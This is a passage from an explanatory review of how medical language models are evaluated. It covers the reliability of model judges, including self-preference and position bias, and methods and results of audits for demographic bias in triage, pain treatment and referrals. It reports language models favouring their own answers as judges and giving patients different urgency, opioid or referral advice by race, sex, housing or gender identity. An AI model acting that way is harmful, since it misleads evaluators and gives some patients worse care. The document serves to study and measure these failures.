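Removing the rubric made little difference to the average bias, which was 1.26 places on 100 questions. Showing the judges which model had written each answer lowered the bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same 200 questions, so hiding names is not much of a safeguard. The bias was smaller in 200 simulated consultations with patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 places depending on the length of the conversation.

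Model judges may simply favor the style and structure of their own writing. The study can't show whether this makes their rankings wrong, because it had no physicians' rankings to compare them with. A GPT judge might detect a real strength in GPT's answers that other judges miss. In either case, the ranking from a single-judge benchmark can change with the choice of judge, so researchers should at least exclude the scores that models give their own answers.

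Clinicians aren't neutral judges either. In Rwanda, the odds that doctors would give a higher score were 2.65 times as high when other clinicians had written the answer, while the odds for GPT-5 were 1.23 times as high when the answer came from its own model family. However, the local clinicians' answers may actually have suited local practice better.

### A different question, a different winner

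Even an impartial judge needs instructions on what the researchers want from an answer. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and the medical model Med42-v2-70B write summaries for 200 hospital admissions. A language model then compared each pair of summaries without being told which model had written which.

When asked which model left out fewer of the facts that appeared in both the notes and the doctor's own summary, the judge chose Med42 in 98 admissions and Llama in 48. When asked which model added fewer facts that the notes supported but the doctor had not included, it chose Llama in 159 admissions and Med42 in 21. The judge chose a winner on both questions in 135 admissions, and in 102 of these (76%) it chose a different model for each question.

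This reversal could occur even with a reliable judge, because a summary that includes more facts will usually omit less and add more, and Med42's summaries contained 14% more facts than Llama's. Two hospitals could use the same judge on the same summaries and confidently choose different models, depending on whether they cared more about omissions or additions. On overall clinical quality, the judge preferred Med42 in 86 admissions and Llama in 77, which is too close to identify a better model. No clinicians took part in this exploratory comparison, so it doesn't show which kind of summary they would want.

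A judge that scores a model's summary by its similarity to the doctor's will penalise the model for leaving out information it never received. Only 18.8% of the facts in the doctors' summaries had support in the notes the models received, partly because doctors make many plans at discharge.

### Narrow questions and shared errors

The best evidence for model judges comes from narrow questions with checkable answers. Dua and colleagues used GPT-OSS 120B to decide whether the notes supported a fact and whether the other summary contained it. Clinicians agreed with 19 of 20 decisions on each question, although with so few items the true agreement could be as low as 76%. Li, Akhtar and colleagues found agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured documentation tasks and 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning. These ranges mix different statistics, but the gap is in the expected direction.

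Model judges can also catch errors that people miss. *Artificial Authority*, a review of model judges in health care, describes a GPT-4o judge that flagged drugs wrongly included in an answer about asthma after human reviewers had overlooked them.

The main argument against relying on model judges is that they can agree because they make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges each miss 10% of dangerous replies. If their errors are independent, all three will miss only 0.1% of these replies. If a shared gap in knowledge makes them miss the same replies, all three will miss 10%, and their agreement will make those replies look safe. Li, Akhtar and colleagues recommend a judge from a different model family for this reason. That should reduce self-preference, but the judges in Rwanda came from three companies and all failed to detect demographic bias.

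In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models, which hospitals can run on their own computers, as judges of German clinical texts. When the researchers reversed the order of two discharge summaries, the judges changed their choice in 17% to 34% of cases. All six switched to the model-written summary more often than to the human-written one. Experts preferred the human-written summary in 84.6% of comparisons, while one of the better judges preferred it in 66.3%.

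Replacing the experts with that judge changed 57.2% of individual ratings and 41.7% of the winners in paired comparisons. The first figure is less serious than it sounds, because it includes one-point differences and experts' own scores also vary. The changed winners are more serious, because a hospital might use such comparisons to choose a model. In a separate test of error detection, the judge that caught the most still missed 10% of major or critical errors (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%) and raised many false alarms.

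### What validation does a judge need?

Many researchers use language models as judges with little validation. Of the 49 studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed, 13 involved no human experts and 36 reported no tests of the judge for bias. Only one study tested for demographic bias.

Before researchers use a model judge's scores in place of clinicians' ratings, at least two clinicians should independently rate a sample of the answers the judge will score, using the same language and rubric. Researchers can then compare the judge's agreement with the clinicians to the clinicians' agreement with each other, which is often weak. Researchers should validate scores, paired choices and error detection separately, because Pakull and colleagues found that a judge that did well in one format often did badly in another.

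A single agreement figure can hide how many dangerous replies a judge misses. Suppose doctors find ten dangerous replies among 100, and the judge flags two of those ten and nothing else. It agrees with the doctors on 92% of the replies but misses eight of the ten dangerous ones. Researchers therefore need separate results for each criterion, including whether the judge is too harsh or too lenient. They also need a sample with many dangerous replies, because even a judge that catches all 60 dangerous replies in a sample could still have a true miss rate of about 5%.

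The judge should also pass some tests that need few or no extra ratings:

- Its choice should stay the same when the order of the answers changes.
- Extra length that adds nothing useful should not raise the score.
- Equivalent answers about patients from different groups should get the same score.
- The winning model should stay the same when a judge from another family replaces the first one.

Li, Akhtar and colleagues propose pass marks for some of these tests, such as a correlation below 0.2 between length and score, but describe them as starting points that still need clinical testing.

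A judge needs to be checked again after any change to its model or prompt, even if the change looks like an improvement. In the study that *Artificial Authority* describes, more detailed scoring guidelines helped cut the judge's average error from 1.20 to 0.62 points on a scale from 0 to 3. But when Pakull and colleagues added detailed rules to their prompts, every judge's scores moved further from the experts'.

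A judge that passes all these checks can stand in for the clinicians who validated it, but it may also repeat any mistakes they share. As Williams and colleagues point out, a judge that disagrees with doctors may sometimes be right. To find out, researchers must compare both sets of judgments with something other than opinion, such as a clear guideline or what later happened to the patient.

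## How is bias in a model's predictions measured?

Researchers look for bias in a model's predictions in three main ways. They compare its error rates between groups of real patients, change a patient's stated group to see whether the prediction changes, or ask people to check its answers to questions written to provoke bias. *Exploring Bias in Medical Applications of Large Language Models* (Rao, Boutrous and colleagues, 2026) defines bias as systematic differences in a model's performance or outputs between groups of patients. A model can show little bias in one of these and a lot in the other.

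### Comparing errors on real patients

Researchers measure a group error gap by running a model on the records of patients whose outcomes they already know and comparing its error rate in each group. In medicine the most important gap is usually in sensitivity, the share of patients with a condition whom the model identifies. A model that finds 90% of heart attacks in men and 80% in women has a sensitivity gap of 10 percentage points. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model correctly identifies as not having it, so a gap in specificity means one group gets a higher rate of false alarms.

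Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Hurtful Words*, made an early measurement of this kind with a clinical language model. They trained BERT, an older kind of model that classifies text rather than writing it, on notes from intensive care patients at a Boston hospital, then tested it on 57 yes-or-no prediction tasks. One was whether the patient would die in hospital. The other 56 covered 28 conditions or groups of conditions, each predicted once from all the notes and once from a single early note. The table shows how many tasks had a statistically significant gap.

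| Group | Sensitivity gaps in the group's favour | Specificity gaps in the group's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 8 of 13 | 16 of 20 |
| English speakers | 2 of 7 | 8 of 9 |
| Black patients | 1 of 5 | 2 of 11 |
| Hispanic patients | 0 of 7 | 20 of 20 |
| Medicare patients | 28 of 33 | 3 of 48 |

Either column alone would be misleading about Hispanic patients. The model missed more of their illnesses but also gave them fewer false alarms, as happens when a model predicts illness less often for one group. For Medicare patients, it mostly did the opposite. Most people on Medicare are 65 or over, so this gap may have more to do with age than with insurance.

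Some of the smaller counts could be partly due to chance. With 57 tests at the usual 5% level, about three would be significant even if the model treated everyone alike. Zhang and colleagues also compared each ethnic or insurance group with whichever other group differed from it most, which makes a chance finding more likely. They report that many of the gaps by ethnicity and insurance remained after they corrected for multiple tests.

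A bigger problem is that hospital billing codes were treated as the correct diagnoses. If doctors had missed heart disease in some of the women, the model would be scored as correct when it missed the disease too. The gap in error rates between groups can therefore look small because the model and the records share a bias.

Many models output a risk instead of a yes or no. Researchers can check whether these risks are calibrated within each group. If they are, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk will turn out to have the condition, among both men and women.

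A model usually can't be fair in all these ways at once. Suppose that among patients with chest pain, 200 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women are having a heart attack. The model catches 80% of the heart attacks in each group, and half of its alarms are correct in each group. It then gives false alarms for 160 of the 800 men without a heart attack (20%), but only 80 of the 900 women without one (9%). The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved that, except in special cases, such conflicts are unavoidable when a condition is more common in one group, so someone has to decide which kind of equality matters most. Zhang and colleagues put sensitivity first because a missed illness is usually worse than a false alarm.

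### Changing only the patient's group

A counterfactual audit changes only the patient's stated group and measures the flip rate, the share of cases in which the model's output changes. Researchers don't need to know what happened to the patient, so they can use invented vignettes as well as real records.

In the opening example of *Hurtful Words*, Zhang and colleagues gave SciBERT, a model trained on scientific papers, a sentence about a patient who "became belligerent and violent" and had it fill in where the patient was sent. It filled in "hospital" when the patient was described as white and "prison" when the patient was described as Black.

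Newer audits are much larger. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) took emergency records from the same Boston hospital and made 9,346 pairs by swapping the patient's sex. The records contain no names, so the researchers added first names typical of the patient's sex and race. They recorded how often each of five models changed the triage level and whether the man or the woman got the more urgent one.

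### No flips and a 10-point gap

A model can pass a counterfactual audit perfectly and still miss more heart attacks in women than in men. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are having heart attacks. 90 of the men and 80 of the women describe crushing chest pain, while the others mention only breathlessness or nausea. Model A recommends the emergency department for everyone with crushing chest pain and a doctor's visit the next day for everyone else.

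Model A catches 90% of the heart attacks in men and 80% in women. But it doesn't use the patient's stated sex, so its flip rate, which is how often changing "man" to "woman" changes the advice, is zero.

Now suppose that model B is more cautious with women and also sends half of those without crushing pain to the emergency department, which raises its sensitivity for women to 90%. The advice would change for all ten of these women if their messages said "man", and for five of the ten men without crushing pain if theirs said "woman". That makes 15 flips in 200 cases.

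| Model | Heart attacks caught in men | Heart attacks caught in women | Sensitivity gap | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which ignores sex | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 10 points | 0% |
| B, which is more cautious with women | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 0 points | 7.5% |

A hospital would choose model A if it ran only the counterfactual audit, but model B if it measured only sensitivity. Model B catches ten more heart attacks, though it probably also sends more healthy women to the emergency department.

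The two kinds of measurement can also conflict in real models. In their triage audit, Young and Matthews found that DeepSeek-V3.1 was almost equally well calibrated for men and women, but most of its flips gave the woman the less urgent level.

### Questions written to provoke bias

Error rates and flips suit predictions such as a triage level, but they reveal little about free text, where a model might repeat a stereotype or answer as if a false belief about race were true. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues at Google (2024) had people look for such problems. They built EquityMedQA, a collection of 4,619 questions in seven sets, and used it to test Google's own Med-PaLM 2.

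Some of the questions contain an offensive or false premise. Others sound ordinary but are easy to answer badly. In one, a Black patient in intensive care is increasingly short of breath, but the oxygen monitor keeps showing 98%. These monitors can read too high on dark skin, so a good answer would include a warning that the patient's true oxygen level may be lower.

Raters looked for six kinds of bias:

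- information that is wrong for some groups
- advice that leaves out some groups' experiences
- stereotypes
- blaming patients for things outside their control
- accepting a biased premise
- anything that could deny some groups care or information

They judged answers singly, in pairs from different sources, or in pairs where only the patient's identity or circumstances differed.

Experts in health equity reported bias in 12.6% of their ratings of Med-PaLM 2's answers to EquityMedQA, compared with 3.0% for common health questions. Neither figure estimates how often patients would see a biased answer, because the first depends on how strongly the questions provoke bias. Pfohl and colleagues also based some of EquityMedQA's question sets on Med-PaLM 2's earlier failures, so the collection may be harder for that model than for others.

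The amount of bias found depends even more on who rates the answers. Three groups rated the same 238 answers, and each group gave about three ratings per answer.

| Raters | Single ratings that reported bias | Answers a majority rated as biased |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 8% | 2% |
| Health equity experts | 22% | 8% |
| Members of the public | 43% | 21% |

Reports of bias also varied with age among the public. People aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68% of their ratings, and people aged 65 or over in 22%. When Med-PaLM 2 repeated a false belief about differences in skin thickness between Black and White patients, only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts reported it, so the difference between the physicians' and the public's ratings doesn't show that the physicians were right and the public was oversensitive. A question set like this is good for finding kinds of bias that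 nobody had thought to count, but poor for measuring how common they are.

### When is a difference justified?

A difference between groups in a model's predictions is clinically justified if the characteristic changes the likely diagnosis, or the likely benefit or harm of a treatment, given everything else known about the patient. For example, a 30-year-old woman with lower abdominal pain may need a pregnancy test, but a man does not. Vague chest discomfort is more worrying at 75 than at 25. Sickle cell disease is more common in people with African ancestry, so ancestry can be a useful clue when a patient has unexplained bone pain and anaemia, but it no longer helps with the diagnosis once a blood test has confirmed the disease.

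Other differences seem medically justified but are not. Some older formulas for kidney function adjust the result for Black patients, but the newer, recommended ones do not, so a model should give the same estimate regardless of race. The invented patient with chest pain should go to an emergency department regardless of sex or race, so a model would be wrong to change its answer based on either.

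A model is sometimes right to answer differently for different patients, and researchers have accounted for this in several ways. In their triage audit, Young and Matthews left out pregnancy-related visits and did not swap the patient's sex in 22 other sex-linked cases. Pfohl and colleagues showed raters pairs of questions that differed only in the patient's identity or circumstances, and first asked them whether the ideal answers should differ. If so, giving both patients the same answer could be biased.

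In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) listed in advance the directions in which a model's decisions could defensibly differ between patients. For a patient who speaks little English, an earlier follow-up visit is defensible but a later one is not. When a model decides on pain relief or urgency, they treat no difference based on insurance as defensible. They also treat no difference based on age as defensible, because doctors sometimes underestimate how ill older patients are and sometimes treat them too aggressively at the end of life. The age rule could count a medically sound difference between a 25-year-old and a 75-year-old as bias. No independent clinician has approved the list.

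Experts may disagree about which differences between a model's answers are justified. When Pfohl and colleagues asked whether the ideal answers to two questions should differ, agreement beyond chance was 0.47 among physicians and 0.26 among equity experts. Researchers should therefore decide which differences they will accept before they run the model. Otherwise they could explain away an unwelcome result or count a sound medical judgement as bias.

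### Flips that have nothing to do with the patient's group

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can give two different answers to the same case. The instability floor is the flip rate (the share of cases where the answer changes) when researchers rerun cases unchanged. If the floor is 9%, researchers would expect a 9% flip rate between men and women even if the patient's sex had no effect on the model's answers.

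For a yes-or-no decision, the floor follows from the probability p that the model says yes. Two runs differ if the first is a yes and the second a no, or the other way round:

floor = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

Now suppose the model says yes with probability p₁ for one version of the case and p₂ for the other. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that:

expected flip rate = (floor₁ + floor₂) / 2 + (p₂ − p₁)²

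Suppose a model recommends intensive care 30% of the time when the patient is described as a man and 40% when described as a woman. The floors are 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for the man and 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 for the woman, which average 0.45. The expected flip rate is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46. The patient's sex changes the chance of intensive care by ten percentage points but raises the flip rate only 0.01 above the average floor, so a flip rate close to the floor is not evidence that a model is fair.

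The choice of floor also affects the result. Researchers who measured it only on the man's version would compare 0.46 with 0.42 and overstate the excess fourfold. With only the woman's version, they would compare 0.46 with 0.48 and find a negative excess despite a real effect.

In August and September 2026, Bellibatlu and colleagues measured floors by running each model repeatedly through 16 invented cases, from triage to follow-up, and comparing six yes-or-no decisions between runs. The decisions of the main model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, differed in 374 of 4,320 comparisons, or 8.7%.

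| Model | Instability floor | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.5% | 0.4% to 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.7% | 3.7% to 9.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | 5.6% to 11.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.5% | 6.8% to 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% | 18.1% to 24.8% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 23.7% | 19.4% to 28.4% |

The floor can't be guessed from a model's size, since the two smallest models with known sizes, Qwen3 4B and Phi-3 Mini, are at opposite ends of the table. The floor also varies by decision. For the main model, it was 2.2% for whether to move a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for whether to be cautious about controlled drugs. The researchers gave the model no criteria for caution, so some of the disagreement may come from a vague question.

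Users can often lower the floor by setting the model's "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero. This removed all disagreement between runs in three of the four models that the team ran on its own computer, but the answers of a model on a commercial server still differed 2.3% of the time. Taking the majority answer from five runs cut the main model's floor by 39%. A hospital that uses single answers at the normal temperature still needs to audit the model that way, because setting the temperature to zero or taking a majority answer in effect creates a different system.

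### Counting the direction of the flips

Flip rates hide small effects because they count changes that harm women together with changes that harm men. A signed paired test counts them separately. The usual one is McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs that flipped and tests whether they split more unevenly between the two directions than they would by chance if both were equally likely.

In 1,000 cases like the one above, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, only the woman would go to intensive care in about 280 pairs, and only the man in about 180. A fair coin would give a split that uneven less than once in 100,000 tries, so the effect would be clear. But the flip rate would be 46% against a floor of 45%, a difference far too small to detect with 1,000 cases.

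The direction of the changes can also matter when flip rates are large. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) reports that one model changed its triage level in 18.8% of cases when the text mentioned stable housing and in 18.2% when it mentioned unstable housing or homelessness. The rates were almost the same, but nearly all the changes for stable housing made the case less urgent, while most of the changes for unstable housing or homelessness made it more urgent.

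The signed test needs only one run of each version, but it can miss effects that cancel out across cases. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated a model whose chance of answering yes rose by ten percentage points for one group in every case. With 300 cases, the test detected this 94% of the time, but only 5% of the time when the chance rose in half the cases and fell in the other half. Researchers have to run each version of each case many times, or test the conditions separately, to detect that a model favours men with chest pain and women with headaches.

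### Labels, names and other cues

Researchers also have to decide how to tell the model the patient's group. A stated label, such as "a 58-year-old Black man", is clear. But developers train models to be careful about race, so the model may behave better with a label than it would with an ordinary record. Names are more natural, but they indicate the group less clearly and also suggest other things. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study outside medicine, found that the order in which names appeared contributed most to which ones models favoured, and that gender, age and popularity all contributed more than race.

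*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of demographic cue in 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice: names, stated labels, earlier conversations and, for race, African American English. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. A typical health question described a symptom and asked whether to see a doctor.

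Researchers measured how far each cue to a user's race moved a model's answer to each question, then correlated these shifts. The correlation was about 0.98 between Black and White users when the kind of cue was the same, but about 0.66 between different kinds of cue for the same group. The shifts therefore depended more on the kind of cue than on the race it signalled. Changing the kind of cue sometimes even reversed the direction of the estimated bias, as it did for GPT-5.2's legal advice. The shifts caused by dialect matched those from other cues least well, perhaps because dialect changes the wording of the whole question.

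An audit that varies only one kind of cue, such as a patient's name or stated sex, can support conclusions only about that cue. Young and Matthews separated the two in their triage audit. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured men when only the stated sex changed, while Gemini 3 Flash did so only when the name changed as well.

One name per group is not enough either. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, November 2026) used two names for each combination of race and sex in six invented cases. Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate other patients' pain slightly higher than White men's, but nearly all of the difference came from one of the two White men, Greg Baker. On a scale from 0 to 10, the model rated other patients' pain 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If Greg Baker had been the only White man in the study,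 the effect of his name could have been mistaken for racial bias. The researchers did not formally test the difference between the two names.

Comparing a labelled case with an unlabelled one can also mislead, because any label may change the output. In the open-source triage audit, stating that the patient was White changed one model's triage level in 4.8% of cases, and stating that the patient was Black changed it in 4.3%. Both versions of a case should have a label of similar length, and a control with an irrelevant detail, such as eye colour, can show how much adding any words changes the output.

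### Runs, tests and sample size

The test cases must require the model to make a judgment. In a pilot for the pain audit, the cases included the patient's own pain score, and the four models copied it in 61% to 100% of their answers. Such a test would find no bias because the models aren't assessing the pain themselves. A test would also find no bias if nearly every patient gets the drug in question.

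Many systems let researchers set a seed, a number intended to fix the model's random choices. Using the same seed for both versions of a case can reduce random flips, but in the pain audit it made no difference for half of the set-ups that accepted one. Sharing a seed can also make a model look steadier than it is, because the floor compares runs with different seeds. With stated labels and the same seed, changing the patient's identity changed Gemma's decision on strong opioids in 5.7% of pairs, well below the floor of 17.9%. With different seeds for the two identities, the rate was 19.3%, slightly above the floor.

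Audits with many groups, models and outcomes also produce many chances for a false finding. The pain audit made 1,386 comparisons. If they were independent and no model treated any group differently, about 69 would still fall below the usual threshold of p = 0.05. In fact 25 did. Young and Matthews used two corrections:

- The Holm method limits the chance of even one false finding within a set of tests. They applied it to the seven comparisons for each model, set of cases, cue and outcome, and six differences survived.
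- The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. They applied it to all 1,386 comparisons, and none survived.

Whether there were six findings or none depended on how the tests were grouped, so researchers should fix the grouping before they see the results.

An equivalence test can support the claim that two groups get the same treatment, whereas a non-significant difference may only mean that the study was too small. Researchers first choose the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then check whether the confidence interval for the difference, usually a 90% interval, lies entirely within that margin. In the pain audit's first study, every difference in pain score was within one point, but with only six cases the researchers couldn't rule out a difference of 20 percentage points in the share of patients offered strong opioids. One point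 is a generous margin for an average difference between groups, so they also reported narrower margins for the 50 cases in their second study.

More runs can't make up for too few cases. With six cases, the lowest possible p-value in the pain audit's case-level test was 0.031, so no result could have stayed significant after correction for seven comparisons, however many times the models answered. In the simulation by Bellibatlu and colleagues, the signed test detected the ten-point shift 44% of the time with 100 cases, less than half as often as with 300. The floor they measured also fell from 13.6% in an early set of four cases to 8.7% in the full set of 16.

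A study of error gaps needs even more patients, because only those with the condition count towards sensitivity. Researchers would need about 200 heart attacks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 90% and 80% sensitivity. If 5% of patients with chest pain are having a heart attack, they would need records from about 4,000 men and 4,000 women, with a reliable diagnosis for each. The cost of collecting these records is probably one reason so many researchers run counterfactual audits instead.

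## What do bias audits find, and why do they disagree?

Some audits find that language models treat patient groups very differently, some find no difference, and a few find small differences in favour of minority patients. The most consistent effects come from a patient's housing, income, gender identity or psychiatric history. The effects of race and sex vary far more between audits, in both size and direction.

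### Early audits of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) set the pattern for many later audits when they evaluated GPT-4 in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They tested it on writing teaching cases, diagnosing patients, planning care and judging what patients were like. When asked for a patient with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, GPT-4 described a Black patient 97% of the time and a Black woman 81% of the time (Lee, Shang and colleagues, *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, 2026). Sarcoidosis is more common in Black Americans, but these figures exaggerate the difference. GPT-4 also recommended advanced imaging, such as CT scans, 9% less often for Black patients than for White patients, according to the systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*.

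*Unmasking and Quantifying Racial Bias of Large Language Models* tested how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predict costs, hospital stays and survival for real patients. Both models predicted higher costs and longer stays for White patients. GPT-3.5 predicted a death rate of 56.5% for White patients and 62.3% for Black patients.

Other teams found no bias. One gave ChatGPT 100 records of patients with HIV, changed only race or ethnicity, and compared the tone and reading ease of its text. *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4* labelled the patients in 45 vignettes as White or Black and found no significant effect. Neither result is strong evidence of fairness. A model can write equally pleasant text about two patients while recommending fewer scans for one of them. In the second study, 45 vignettes are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

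*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) repeated the GPT-4 design with three Chinese models (Qwen-turbo, Ernie Lite 8K and Baichuan2-turbo). The study changed the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance in 19 cases. In 11 of them, at least one change significantly affected how high the models ranked the experts' preferred diagnosis. Insured patients did better in the two cases where insurance mattered, but no other group consistently gained or lost. The differences in treatment advice were more consistent. The models recommended pain medication more often for men and more often referred uninsured, low-income and minority patients to other hospitals.

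### Housing, income and gender identity

The largest audit is *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, by Omar, Soffer and colleagues. The version that *Nature Medicine* published in April 2025 covers nine models and 1,000 emergency cases. Each case appeared once without a label and 31 times with labels describing the patient's race, income, housing, sexual orientation or gender identity. The models produced over 1.7 million answers. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou reports in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) that they recommended a mental health assessment for some LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as the clinical facts called for. The models also recommended more CT and MRI scans for high-income patients.

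The "six to seven times" figure compares the models' answers with what physicians thought the case needed, not with the models' own answers to the same case without an identity label. If the models refer too many patients of every kind, part of that ratio is unrelated to the patient's identity.

A later study by some of the same researchers used the unlabelled case as the comparison and found much smaller effects. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 34 versions of 100 invented patients with bowel complaints. They ran the models in June 2025 and asked four questions about each patient. The largest and most frequent differences were in referrals for mental health care.

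| Stated label | Odds ratio for mental health referral | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Black and unhoused | 1.63 | 1.33 to 1.99 |
| Black transgender woman | 1.50 | 1.23 to 1.84 |
| Low income | 1.49 | 1.21 to 1.82 |
| Unemployed | 1.48 | 1.21 to 1.81 |
| Black transgender man | 1.44 | 1.18 to 1.77 |

An odds ratio of 1.5 means that if a model refers 20% of unlabelled patients, it refers about 27% of patients with the label. Some of this difference could be defensible for unhoused patients, who have more mental illness on average. It is harder to defend for someone whose only complaint is abdominal pain, particularly if the referral replaces a proper search for a physical cause. The effects may also depend on the cases used, because a single model, OpenAI's o1, wrote all 100.

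### Emergency triage

Some of the largest differences by sex and race appear in triage audits. Young and Matthews tested five models on emergency triage and found that swapping the patient's sex changed the urgency level in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model.

Lee and colleagues wrote 12 versions of each of 190 real emergency records, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial groups. Urgency runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The table shows which groups each model rated most and least urgent on average.

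| Model | Most urgent on average | Least urgent on average | Gap in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Native Hawaiian women | White men | 0.66 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Native Hawaiian women | American Indian men | 0.63 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Black women | White men and Asian men | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | Hispanic men | American Indian men and women | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Hispanic men | Black men | 0.08 |
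| o3-mini | Native Hawaiian women | Native Hawaiian men | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | American Indian men and Native Hawaiian men | White men | 0.06 |

Differences by race were statistically significant for every model except Gemini and o3-mini. Lee and colleagues write that White men came last in all seven models, but their figures show this for only three, including one tie.

The four largest gaps may also be inflated. The averages for Llama, Gemini and o3-mini are consistent with 190 patients. The averages for the other four models are fractions with denominators between 42 and 65, which suggests that each was calculated from only that many patients. If those were the patients for whom the model's answer varied, GPT-4o mini's gap across all 190 would be about 0.23. Lee and colleagues report nearly the same gap when GPT-4o mini used chain of thought, writing out its reasoning before it answered.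 They conclude that chain of thought reduces bias, but a change in which patients they counted could also explain the drop.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* tested models on 352 children's emergency visits. Although the prompt told the models to ignore race, language, insurance and housing, adding one phrase about race or language changed the urgency level in 19% of cases for Qwen2.5 7B and 53% for GPT-OSS 120B. The rate was 5% for a copy of Qwen2.5 7B that the researchers had trained on triage cases. To check that this copy wasn't simply ignoring everything they added, the researchers also wrote that the child was having a seizure, and it raised the urgency in every case.

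A change in triage level doesn't necessarily harm anyone. *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization* (Jarrett, Yun and colleagues, 2026) linked changes in priority to patients' outcomes. According to Young and Matthews' summary, age, homelessness, substance use, frequent visits and a history of psychiatric illness all led to harmful changes, while race, language and insurance did not.

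The wording of a note can have similar effects. Young and Matthews describe another audit in which one sentence of stigmatising language, which blames patients or casts doubt on what they report, was enough to influence a model's decision. The more of this language a note contained, the more the models leaned towards less aggressive treatment. If clinicians write this way more often about some groups, a model could give those groups worse care even without reacting to race or sex. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) supports this idea. It tested positive and negative versions of 32 background details in descriptions of emergency patients and found that such details can lead to discrimination in triage.

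### No clear bias in pain treatment

The strongest evidence of equal treatment comes from the November 2026 pain audit by Young and Matthews. They tested 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Some were tested at more than one reasoning setting, which gave 24 configurations. None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Six were significant under a narrower correction, and all six favoured Black patients over White men. For example, with reasoning switched on, DeepSeek offered opioids to Black men ten percentage points more often than to White men.

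The audit found no difference in pain scores. On the 50 cases that a clinician wrote, the confidence intervals ruled out any gap larger than about a quarter of a point on a 0-to-10 scale.

The opioid results are less certain. The 50 cases greatly narrowed the 20-point uncertainty left by the six cases in the first part of the audit, and 229 of 238 comparisons ruled out a ten-point difference in how often the models offered an opioid. The least precise comparison was still compatible with a 16-point difference. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on these cases also offered an opioid to at least 95% of the White men. If a model offers an opioid to nearly everyone, the results may not show a bias that would appear in closer decisions.

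In the first part of the audit, Llama 3.2 3B gave every version of a case the same pain score, whoever the patient was and however often the researchers asked. This consistency is also weak evidence, because the model may only have been matching each type of injury or illness to a number.

The choice of model affected the recommended treatment far more than the patient's identity did. Gemma 3 12B recommended the high opioid dose for white men in 6% of its answers, while Llama 3.2 3B did so in 93%. Gemma also recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often on a commercial server than as a compressed copy on the researchers' own computer. The software and prompt template differed too, so compression may not be the cause. A hospital that relies on someone else's audit of "Gemma 3" could therefore be using a system whose pain treatment recommendations are quite different from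 those audited.

An earlier audit by a separate team also found no bias in pain treatment. Cameron Young and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 and Gemini 40 real cases, each with every combination of race and sex. Neither race nor sex affected pain ratings or opioid recommendations.

### Why the results differ

Newer models seem less biased in pain treatment. The 2021 study that introduced the 50 cases found significant differences by race and gender in GPT-2 and GPT-3, while Young and Matthews found little difference when they tested 14 newer models on the same cases. But the age of the models can't explain most of the disagreement, because GPT-4 recommended less imaging for Black patients in one audit and treated pain equally in another.

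Newer models may also be biased in favour of some minority groups over White men. Lee and colleagues found differences of this kind, as did Young and Matthews. Both teams suggest that developers may have caused this by training models to be careful about race, but neither tested the idea.

The decision researchers ask for seems to affect an audit's findings more than the model's age does. In the gastroenterology audit, the same models read about the same patients, yet the labels affected mental health referrals more than decisions about tests or endoscopy. A description of bowel symptoms contains little information about mental health, so the label can influence the answer more. A pain case usually contains much stronger clues, and in the pain audit the case itself accounted for at least 79% of the variation in every model's pain scores.

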